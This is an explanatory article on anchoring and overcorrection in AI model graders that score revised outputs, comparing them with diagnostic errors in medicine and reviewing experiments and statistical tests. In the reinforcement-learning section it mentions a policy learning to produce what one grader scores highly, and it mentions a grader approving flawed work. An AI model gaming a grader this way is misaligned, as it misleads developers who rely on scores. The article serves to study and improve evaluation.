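# Anchoring and overcorrection in model graders that score revised outputs: tests and remedies drawn from research on medical diagnosis

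## Model graders, revised outputs and the comparison with medical diagnosis

A model grader is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers use graders to check drafts, decide which to release, and supply the training signal for new models. In all of these uses, a grader may judge a piece of work and later judge a revised version. The second time, it may stay too close to its earlier conclusion or give up a sound one too easily. Doctors run the same two risks whenever a test result arrives after they have made a diagnosis, and medical researchers have studied both for decades.

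*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes one such case on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed brain vasculitis, started him on steroids and an immune-suppressing drug, and sent him home when he improved. He continued to feel well, but repeat scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after his first visit he returned, disoriented and losing his ability to use language, and a second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Reviewers who later read his chart saw that the doctors had gradually come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, both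 in their notes and in their thinking, so nobody reconsidered it when the scans conflicted with it.

Newman-Toker does not fault the first diagnosis, which explained all the symptoms and was supported by a biopsy. But the team probably gave too much weight to the man's later improvement on steroids, which was weak evidence for vasculitis because steroids also ease the swelling around a brain tumour. Newman-Toker names two errors here. Anchoring means keeping a judgment closer to an earlier value than the evidence warrants. Premature closure means accepting an early judgment and then giving later evidence too little attention, as in the medical saying "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." The opposite fault is over-revision, which means changing a judgment by more than the new evidence warrants. One form is overcorrection, in which a judge becomes too severe after an error or after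 being told to find faults, and starts rejecting correct work.

The reviewers already knew the outcome when they read the chart, and Newman-Toker warns that hindsight distorts such reviews. The case illustrates the errors well but cannot show how common they are.

### Policies, rubrics and scores

The grader scores the outputs of a model called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its better-scoring outputs more likely. A score used to train a model this way is called a reward. In the notation of *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating scoring criteria, the policy receives a query x and produces a response y, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average score s(x, y) over many queries.

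Most graders work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a grading feature from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends criteria that a grader can check, such as whether a file has a price column with numbers in it. Vague ones, such as whether the data looks good, produce noisy scores. With m criteria c₁ to cₘ, and a verdict v of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, *RubricArmor* defines the score as the share of criteria that the response meets:

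s(x, y) = (1/m) × [v(x, y, c₁) + … + v(x, y, cₘ)]

A draft that meets five of seven criteria therefore scores 0.71. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for such graders, can also weight some criteria more heavily and subtract points for serious faults. Other graders give one overall mark. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), graders marked answers from 0 to 5, and the acceptance threshold, the score an output needs to pass, was 4.0.

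The context window is the text that a model can take into account on a single call, including its instructions, the rubric, the output to score, and anything else the developer's software puts there. A language model has no memory of its own between calls. Its answer depends on that text and on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

### Three settings in which graders score repeatedly

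In a refinement loop, the policy revises one answer over several rounds, using the grader's comments on each version to write the next. An engineering article that Anthropic published in March 2026 describes such a loop for designing web pages. The grader opened each page in a browser, scored it on four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and wrote a critique. Runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer who built the system regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. In one run, on a website for a Dutch art museum, the policy discarded its ninth version and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional walk-through gallery. A revision can therefore be anything from a small correction to a different piece of work, and it can be worse than the version it replaces.

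A gate adds a pass mark. Drafts that fall short go back to the policy with the grader's reasons, and drafts that pass leave the system. In *Outcomes*, a worked example for Anthropic's grading feature, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked a policy for a short brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The rubric required seven topics and set a specific standard for each. The first draft met five. It gave no figure for the fees that utilities charge for peak demand, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news article when the rubric required an official filing. The second draft met six, because the new source turned out to be a press release filed with the regulator. The third draft passed. The grader's count rose from five to seven because the drafts improved, which is the right reason for a score to rise.

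A gate sends back only outputs that fail, so any earlier score attached to a returning draft is a failing score. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced this in their experiment by drawing every prior score from below the threshold. A grader that anchors on these scores will therefore tend to reject revisions that deserve to pass. In a refinement loop with no pass mark, a high earlier score could equally lead the grader to score a version that has got worse too highly.

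Reinforcement learning is the third setting, in which the policy itself changes between rounds. In a small example, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. They used 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria. They kept a fifth for validation and trained on the rest for five passes, sampling eight answers per prompt in each pass. The grader scored roughly 12,800 answers for about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. On the validation prompts, the best version of the policy scored 0.795, against 0.756 before training. When a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored fresh answers from both versions, the gain was only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. A rising score can mean that the policy has improved or that it has learned to produce what one particular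 grader scores highly. Persistent errors in a grader also do more harm when a policy is trained on its scores.

A grader can make thousands of judgments on a single problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) searched for proofs of competition problems by starting with a pool of 64 candidate proofs and having the grader check each one 64 separate times. The system then rewrote the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks.

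### How an earlier judgment reaches a later one

Because a model has only its context window and its weights to go on, an earlier judgment must travel through one or the other. There are five common routes:

- a score left in the prompt
- a conversation that continues from one judgment to the next
- scored examples
- a rubric that someone rewrites after errors
- a grader that developers retrain on its own verdicts

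Leaving an earlier score in the prompt is the most direct way to anchor a grader. Software that tracks revisions often attaches a record to each draft, and the grader receives both. Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated this with a short block of text containing the attempt number, a note that the submission was a revision, and the prior score. They did not ask the grader to use that score, and they had drawn it at random, so any influence it had on the new score was an error.

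A continuing conversation keeps the grader's earlier verdicts word for word. Developers often judge many items in one conversation because it is cheaper than opening a new one for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on three yes-or-no tasks: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged an item in a clean conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts on other items. The model's usual verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit puts the average shift at about five percentage points towards "no". The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence, since by the paper's own formula a history of mostly "no" verdicts made a further "no" less likely. Because the earlier verdicts concerned other items, the result applies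 more directly to a grader working through a queue than to one that scores the same draft twice.

Developers deliberately add scored examples to show the grader what a 2 or a 4 looks like. An engineer at Anthropic used them to keep scores from drifting between rounds. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the grader first scores one answer from the same category, and that score then goes into the prompt for every candidate answer. The paper calls this anchoring the scale, and it is useful up to a point. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave their grader five marked examples of students' chemistry answers, its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right verdicts became wrong.

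A scored example can also pull a grader's scores too close to its own. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a grader for a financial-advice assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested five graders with reference answers of different quality. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five tended to give scores close to it. A reference with full marks had less of this effect and generally produced the best agreement with human raters.

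Rewriting the rubric passes on a lesson from earlier judgments without passing on the judgments themselves. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) gives an example from the grading of teachers' written comments on students' mathematics. The grader had been giving 1 point to comments that only credited a student with "some understanding", when the rubric called for 0. A second model diagnosed the mistake and proposed a rule that vague praise without detailed analysis scores 0. It also checked whether the rule would cause other kinds of error, since a rule written to stop one mistake can make a grader too strict elsewhere. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) runs a similar process in rounds, with a model that adds, splits, rewrites or merges criteria after each set of failures. Anthropic's grader had early on found real faults in an application and approved the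 work anyway. Anthropic's engineer read the grader's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its prompt by hand.

Retraining a grader on its earlier judgments builds them into its weights. Shao and colleagues trained their proof grader first on marks from mathematicians and later on labels from an automated procedure. The grader wrote several independent analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a fault, further model calls checked whether the fault was real, and the majority verdict was used. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received full marks. The remaining proofs were sent to human experts or dropped from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human markers entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with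 expert judgment, but a fault that the grader consistently misses would go undetected at every step, and the mislabeled proof would become a training example.

A grader that starts with no history cannot anchor on a score it never sees. In Nowicki and Bhat's example, each round opens a new grader with an empty context window, and that grader reads only the rubric and the current draft. Temkit recommends the same for graders that work through a queue. Anthropic's later application-building system instead ran its agents in one continuous session, with automatic summaries of the older material. A fresh call removes the old score and conversation, provided the draft does not mention them, but it leaves in place any scored examples, the rewritten rubric and the retrained weights. A fresh grader can also repeat its predecessor's mistake because it is the same model reading the same rubric. This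 kind of consistent error needs a different remedy from anchoring.

### What medicine can contribute

The comparison with diagnosis pairs the parts of the two situations as follows.

| Medical diagnosis | Model grading |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Grader |
| Patient | Output |
| First impression | Prior score |
| New finding | Revision |
| Second opinion | Fresh grader |

Some of these parallels are weaker than others. A patient's disease usually stays the same between visits, but a revision changes the output being graded, which affects how far the score should move. A second opinion comes from a doctor with different training, while a fresh grader is often a copy of the first.

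The table is mainly useful as a source of experiments. Researchers can show clinicians the same case with and without an earlier diagnosis, or add a finding that contradicts that diagnosis, and count how many change their minds. The equivalent test for a grader holds the output fixed and varies the prior score, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did. Research on people also suggests testing items the grader is unsure about. Temkit notes that people are easiest to sway when they are unsure, and found a similar pattern in models. Earlier verdicts had about twice the standardised effect on items where a model's own answers varied most between runs.

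None of this proves that clinicians and graders go wrong for the same reason. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. Kapetanovic and colleagues take that work as their starting point but do not claim to have found the same process in graders. Their design cannot separate the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt number beside it.

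Some of the causes in Newman-Toker's account of the glioblastoma case don't apply to graders. For example, doctors who have begun a treatment tend to stop questioning the diagnosis behind it, but graders don't treat patients. Another cause, the loss of information about uncertainty, does apply. The pathologist's doubts about the first biopsy never fully reached the treating team, and the team's own doubts dropped out of the notes over the following months. Newman-Toker suggests that doctors record how certain they are beside each diagnosis. A prior score in a grader's prompt usually comes without any such indication, so a borderline 3 looks the same as a confident one.

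## Deciding how far a score should move

If a grader gives a draft 3.0 and its revision 3.5, we can't tell whether the second score is anchored or overcorrected without knowing what it should have been. Research on diagnosis only partly answers this, because successive findings about a patient usually concern one fixed disease, while a revision changes the thing being graded. The old score is evidence about the new draft only to the extent that the two drafts are similar.

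### The ideal update after a revision

Suppose a grader gives draft 1 a score of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The score has an error variance of 0.25, so it typically differs from the draft's true quality by half a point. Past revisions have added 0.3 on average, with a variance of 0.25. Before anyone reads draft 2, the best guess for its quality is 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3. The two variances add, so this guess has a variance of 0.5.

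The grader now reads draft 2 without seeing the old score and gives it 4.2, again with an error variance of 0.25. The best combination of the two estimates gives more weight to the one with less variance. The weight on the fresh reading is

w = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

and the ideal estimate is

3.3 + 2/3 × (4.2 − 3.3) = 3.9

The combined estimate has an error variance of about 0.17, lower than that of the fresh reading alone. A score of 3.5 gives the fresh reading a weight of only 0.22, so it is anchored. A score of 4.5 is over-revised because it is above the fresh reading, and no weighted average of 3.3 and 4.2 can exceed 4.2.

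The right weight depends on how much the revision could have changed. In the table, draft 1 always scores 3.0 and the fresh reading is always 4.2.

| What happened between the scores | Average gain | Variance of gain | Weight on fresh reading | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same draft | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| Ordinary revision | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 3.90 |
| Complete rebuild | 0.3 | 4 | 0.94 | 4.15 |
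| Earlier score was random | – | – | 1.00 | 4.20 |

The last row describes the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, in which the prior scores were random and should have had a weight of zero. But the graders were not told that the scores were random, and a grader that treated one as a genuine earlier score had some reason to use it.

How a grader's scores vary with the prior score helps separate reasonable use of that score from distortion. In the ordinary revision above, each extra point on draft 1 should raise the estimate for draft 2 by a third of a point. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, each extra point on the prior score raised its new score by 0.27, which is roughly how a grader would treat a real earlier score. On a creative-writing task, adding the revision record lowered the same model's scores by almost the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A grader using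 the prior score as evidence would have given a lower score after a 1.0 than after a 3.9.

### Measuring the noise

To use this standard, a developer has to estimate the variances. The obvious method is to score one draft several times in fresh calls. *Rating Roulette* (2025) did this with answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and measured agreement between the repeated scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, both below the usual threshold of 0.8.

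Repeated scoring can also make a grader look better than it is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that most graders were consistent after a single scoring. Much of the remaining variation came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature at zero, one grader gave the same score every time. Each grader was still biased in its own direction, and in the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The error variance in the formula should therefore be estimated by comparing the grader's scores with trusted human scores, since repeated scoring gives only a lower bound.

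Hepatologists face a similar problem when they repeat a test to see whether a patient's liver is recovering. In *Variability in non-invasive tests*, Semmler, Lindvig and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimal detectable change, the smallest change that exceeds expected measurement variability with 95% confidence. For two measurements of liver stiffness on the same day, a second result anywhere from 43% below the first to 54% above it could be noise. The test still did well on standard agreement statistics, because these mostly reflect whether patients keep their rank order. A grader can likewise rank a hundred drafts well and still be too noisy to show whether one draft improved. With an error variance of 0.25 in each score, the minimal detectable change is 1.96 × √0.5, or about 1.4 points, which is larger than the rise from 3.0 to 4.2.

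The threshold also varied with the patients. For FIB-4, a score from routine blood tests, it was 0.6 points in people with suspected fatty liver disease and 3.2 points in people with suspected portal hypertension, a complication of advanced disease. Developers should therefore measure a grader's noise near the scores where they make decisions, such as the pass mark.

Semmler and colleagues also studied patients who had a second stiffness measurement because the first was high. Such a group contains more than its share of readings that were too high by chance, so the average falls on retesting even if no liver has changed. This effect, regression to the mean, accounted for 63% to 107% of the fall among patients referred for biopsy, depending on the cut-off, when the researchers estimated it from the wider patient population. (A figure above 100% means that the expected fall was larger than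 the actual one.)

A gate produces the same effect in the other direction, because it sends drafts back for revision when their scores are low. Suppose first drafts have an average quality of 3.5 with a variance of 0.25, and the grader's errors have the same variance. A draft that scores 3.0 then has an expected quality of 3.25, so a second reading of the same text will also average 3.25. A developer who compares raw scores before and after revision would overstate the policy's gain by 0.25. The final estimate in the example hardly changes, from 3.90 to 3.94, but the estimate of what revisions usually add could be badly wrong.

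### Whether grades should be independent

Kapetanovic and colleagues use a different standard, that "each evaluation should stand on its own" in a refinement loop. Their null hypothesis is that average scores stay the same whether or not the grader sees a revision record. By that standard, the right score for draft 2 is 4.2, and the 3.9 presented as ideal is itself anchored. Their pass mark is 4.0, so the draft passes with a score of 4.2 but fails with 3.9.

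The argument for using earlier scores is that they reduce noise. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept that seeing earlier scores sometimes improves human raters' calibration when individual ratings are noisy. In the example, the earlier score cuts the error variance by a third. Someone deciding whether to release draft 2 wants the most accurate estimate available, so they have no reason to ignore the earlier score.

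The purpose of a reward, by contrast, is to credit the present output. Suppose two policies submit the same text and the grader's fresh reading is 4.2 both times. One policy's previous draft scored 3.0 and the other's scored 4.0. The ideal estimates are 3.9 and 4.23, so the second policy earns more for identical work. Both estimates also include a third of the usual gain from revising, which a policy would receive even if its revision improved nothing. A statistically sound estimate can therefore give a policy the wrong incentive, and the problem grows when training repeats it over many rounds.

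The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the formula suggests if both scores come from the same model, because the formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. Averaging reduces noise but not a bias that both scores share. If the grader overrates this policy's style by 0.4 points, the 3.0 and the 4.2 are both 0.4 too high, and so is their weighted average of 3.9.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise points out that, in benchmarks, a grader's leniency or strictness does not average away over more test questions or more answers. The paper proposes rotating among several graders, which cancels the differences between them but not a bias they all share. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between graders. An earlier score from a different model is therefore likely to add more information than an earlier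 score from the same model. To remove a shared bias, developers need an outside reference, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a set of human-labelled examples is essential for this.

The two sides of the dispute mostly disagree about what a score is for, and a developer can satisfy both. The grader scores each draft without seeing the earlier score, and the new score serves as the reward. When a decision calls for the best estimate, ordinary software combines the two scores. Hiding the earlier score from the grader also avoids counting it twice, since a grader that had seen the earlier 3.0 might already have let it influence the new score of 4.2.

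### The value of a second look at a verdict

Many graders give a yes-or-no verdict. For these, the practical question is whether to let the grader reconsider, because a second look can correct a wrong verdict or overturn a right one.

Let a be the share of verdicts that are right at first, c the share of wrong verdicts that the second look corrects, and b the share of right verdicts that it overturns. Wrong verdicts make up 1 − a of the total, so corrections add (1 − a)c to accuracy and backfires subtract ab:

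change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ab

If a grader gets 80 of 100 verdicts right (a = 0.8) and a second look corrects 40% of the wrong ones (c = 0.4), it fixes 8 of the 20 errors. If the second look also overturns 10% of the right verdicts (b = 0.1), it adds 8 new errors, and accuracy stays at 80%. In general, a second look improves accuracy only if b is below c(1 − a)/a. This limit falls as the grader's initial accuracy rises. With c still at 0.4, it is 0.044 for a grader that is right 90% of the time and 0.021 for one that is right 95% of the time.

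Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this formula for language models that reconsider their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier separated the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones. Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B started with 17% of its answers right on school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% right on reading questions. Each corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but the smaller model overturned 19% of its right answers and the larger one only 5%. The smaller model still gained 25.5 percentage points, while the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model had started with far more wrong answers to correct and far fewer right answers to lose. The same arithmetic applies when a model revises grades.

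The basic formula gives corrections and backfires equal weight. Zhang also gives a version that weights backfires by a factor λ and subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. If a developer considers a backfire twice as bad as a missed correction, λ is 2 and the limit on b in the first example drops from 0.1 to 0.05. Zhang's experiments cover only the case where λ is 1 and the computation penalty is zero.

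*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds in which the model sees only its latest answer. If b and c stay constant, accuracy on a question approaches c/(b + c), regardless of where it started. With c = 0.4 and b = 0.05, the limit is 0.89, and a grader that starts at 0.80 reaches 0.84 after one further look and 0.86 after two. With b = 0.1, the limit is 0.80, which is why the grader in the first example gained nothing. In practice, c will probably fall over time because the grader corrects the easiest mistakes first.

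### Repeated judgments of an unchanged output

Calculating a, b and c requires knowing which verdicts were right. Economists have developed a test of belief changes that works without this knowledge, provided the question stays the same.

Suppose a grader is checking a proof and puts the probability that it is correct at 70%. If the grader expected its next check to raise that figure to 80%, it should already be at 80%. New evidence may push a rational judge's belief up or down, but the judge cannot predict the direction from what it already knows. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If πₜ is the belief at time t, then

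E[πₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = πₜ

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives a clinical version: once a doctor has taken a test result into account, the estimated risk should have no systematic tendency to drift further in the same direction.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a second test from this property. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current belief. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at complete certainty. For a rational judge, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, so a judge whose beliefs move more on average should also gain more certainty on average.

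They illustrate the result with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty also falls by 3/16, from 0.25 × 0.75 at the start to zero after the second toss.

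Too much movement relative to the reduction in uncertainty suggests over-revision, and too little suggests anchoring. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to language models. They had a second model read a model's beliefs before and after a stretch of reasoning from the written text, then fitted a straight line that uses the starting belief to predict the change in belief. The slope of that line is the Martingale Score. A rational judge scores zero, while a positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

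He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting, on contested opinions and on a task close to grading, in which the model used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a conference should accept it. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. The average for paper review was 0.086 per step, so the confidence of a model at 90% rose by about 3.4 percentage points more than that of a model at 50%. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, but the researchers could not show this for paper review. Surprisingly, all three negative scores came from paper review when the models were told to stick to their initial view, where one would expect the most entrenchment.

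Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models chose batches of experiments, saw the results and chose again, and their beliefs moved too much, especially after the first batch of data. The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues mainly measured models reasoning over what they already had, whereas Akke and colleagues kept supplying new data. A grader could become entrenched in its existing judgment as it reasons and still overreact to a new comment or test result.

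Beliefs can't be observed directly, and errors in measuring them can make both tests misleading. If one reading is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, so a rational judge can appear to reverse its opinion. When beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the readings add noise with a variance of 0.01, a rational judge gets a Martingale Score of −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Augenblick and Rabin had already shown that noise also adds twice its own variance to the measured movement at every step. Akke and colleagues pointed out the bias in the Martingale Score and correct it by using the reading from one step earlier, whose noise is unrelated to the current change. In a simulation with a rational judge, the correction changed the score from −0.035 to 0.002. This noise lowers scores, so it cannot explain the positive ones that He and colleagues found.

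An average can also hide two opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A grader that did the same would move its score too far after a vague objection and not far enough after a decisive one, but its overall result on the test could still be near zero. An auditor should therefore run the test separately for weak and strong evidence.

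A bad grader can also pass the test. One that reports 70% whatever it reads shows complete premature closure, yet it passes because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin note that adding the true outcome to the end of each sequence exposes many such cases, but this again requires knowing the right answer.

### What changes when the output has been revised

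The martingale property applies to beliefs about one fixed question. Whether draft 1 meets the standard and whether draft 2 does are different questions, and a rational grader can expect different answers. If revisions improve quality by 0.3 on average, scores should rise by the same amount on average, and that rise is not a sign of bias.

The slope also becomes misleading because weak drafts have more room to improve. Suppose drafts of quality 2 gain a full point when revised and drafts of quality 4 gain 0.2. A grader that scores every draft perfectly would show a slope of −0.4, which would count as severe overreaction under the test.

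A score of 3.3 also gives no indication of how sure the grader is, whereas a probability π implies an uncertainty of π(1 − π). Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without a measure of uncertainty, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be rational. The movement result does hold for scores if the grader also reports a variance. Average squared movement must then equal the average fall in variance.

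An auditor can still use the test by choosing the right starting point. Draft 2's quality is fixed once the draft exists, even before anyone has read it. In the worked example, the belief about that quality starts at 3.3 with a variance of 0.5 and ends at 3.9 with a variance of 0.17. The squared movement is 0.36 and the fall in variance is 0.33, close to the equality that should hold on average. The auditor should test the step from 3.3 to 3.9. Over many drafts, such steps should average zero and show no relation to the starting value. The step from 3.0 to 3.9 mixes the grader's learning about the draft with the policy's improvement. Separating them requires a sound estimate of what revisions usually add, preferably from pairs of drafts that people have scored without knowing which came first. It is simpler to hold the output fixed and change only what the grader is told about its history.

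## Testing whether an earlier score pulls the next one

When the output stays the same and only the history changes, any difference in score beyond the grader's ordinary noise comes from the history. A test for anchoring built on this has four steps:

1. Choose a few dozen outputs of the kind the grader normally sees, including some near the pass mark.
2. Score each output repeatedly in fresh calls with no history. Do this twice, so that the gap between the two sets shows how much scores differ by chance.
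3. Score the same outputs with a history attached. Draw the earlier score at random, so that it carries no information about the output.
4. Work out the average shift for each output, then average over the outputs.

The random draw matters because a grader may be right to move towards a genuine earlier score. Medical researchers have the same difficulty in studies of real patients, since an early diagnosis is often a good clue.

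### Early labels in emergency medicine

When a patient with heart failure becomes short of breath, the cause may be the heart failure itself or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits by heart failure patients with shortness of breath to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and gave only symptoms in the rest.

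| After adjustment for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested 4.6 percentage points fewer patients for clots, and those tests came 15.5 minutes later. Clots were about equally common in both groups over 30 days, which suggests that the doctors had no good reason to test less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in clots runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 points higher. Even at the lower end, the risk of a clot would have been about a fifth lower, whereas testing was a third lower.

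However, patients whose notes mentioned heart failure differed from the others. They had had it longer, had been hospitalized for it more often and had fewer risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor, but the records lacked some signs that doctors use, such as coughing up blood. A nurse may also have known that a patient had repeated flare-ups. A patient who blamed heart failure when talking to the nurse probably did so again with the doctor, so the patient, not the note, may have influenced the doctor. The 30-day comparison also relies on a missed clot continuing to cause symptoms until someone finds it.

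A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, asked 156 medical students to assess a mannequin simulating a patient with a heart attack, voiced by an experienced doctor. When asked why he had come, the patient replied that his family doctor had sent him. Depending on the group, the family doctor had called it a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism. Every other answer came from the same script. Students had four minutes, or five if they had heard the wrong diagnosis.

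With no earlier diagnosis, 48 of 52 students (92%) recognised the heart attack, and with the correct one, 49 of 52 did (94%). With the wrong one, only 14 of 52 did (27%), and 31 repeated the family doctor's mistake. The researchers then tested 44 physicians, giving them either no diagnosis or the wrong one. The wrong diagnosis lowered their success rate from 95% (20 of 21) to 65% (15 of 23), and six of the 23 repeated it. Experience seems to have helped but did not fully protect them. Meyer and colleagues stopped the physician trial about halfway because the difference had already passed a preset limit, and trials that stop early tend to overstate effects. They also tested only one disease and one wrong diagnosis, at one centre.

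Participants had some reason to trust a family doctor, so ignoring the label completely would not have been ideal either. But the script contained strong evidence against a clot. The pain was pressing, spread to the left elbow and neck, and did not change with breathing. Participants who asked where the pain spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right.

The label also affected which evidence the students collected. Of those who heard "pulmonary embolism", 22 ordered a blood test for clots, while nobody in the group without a diagnosis did. The comparison with graders is weaker here because most graders receive the whole output at once, so an earlier score can change how they weigh the evidence but not which evidence they have. A grader that runs code or clicks through a website is closer to the students' position because it chooses what to check.

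### Scores attached to a revision

The first experiments on graders told them that an answer had been revised but did not give them an earlier score. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined "refinement-aware" bias as the change in a refined answer's score when the grader also sees its revision history, including the original answer. They tested six models on 500 questions. The average score given by ChatGPT fell by 5.5%, from 5.23 to 4.94, and GPT-4o's fell by 3.2%. The other four models gave slightly higher scores, with Claude-3.5's rising most, by 2.2%. The direction of the change was therefore inconsistent, although Ye and colleagues describe the bias as favouring refined answers. The graders could also compare the new answer with the original, so the changes in score are not purely an effect of being told that the answer was revised.

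Kapetanovic and colleagues added the earlier score. Their graders saw each text in one of three conditions:

- **No history:** the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision note:** the same, with a statement that the answer is a revision.
- **Full record:** the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random prior score below the pass mark of 4.0.

The researchers used 20 texts, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight models scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four sampling temperatures. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the full-record condition with the no-history condition.

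| Grader | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
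| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the record, although for two the change was tiny. The rises in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. Neither model size nor sampling temperature predicted the effect in any simple way.

The loss of acceptances depends on how many scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's average score moved much less than DeepSeek-R1's, but Gemma-2-9B lost more acceptances. An auditor should report both the average shift and the loss of acceptances, since a small shift can still cause many good drafts to be rejected at a gate.

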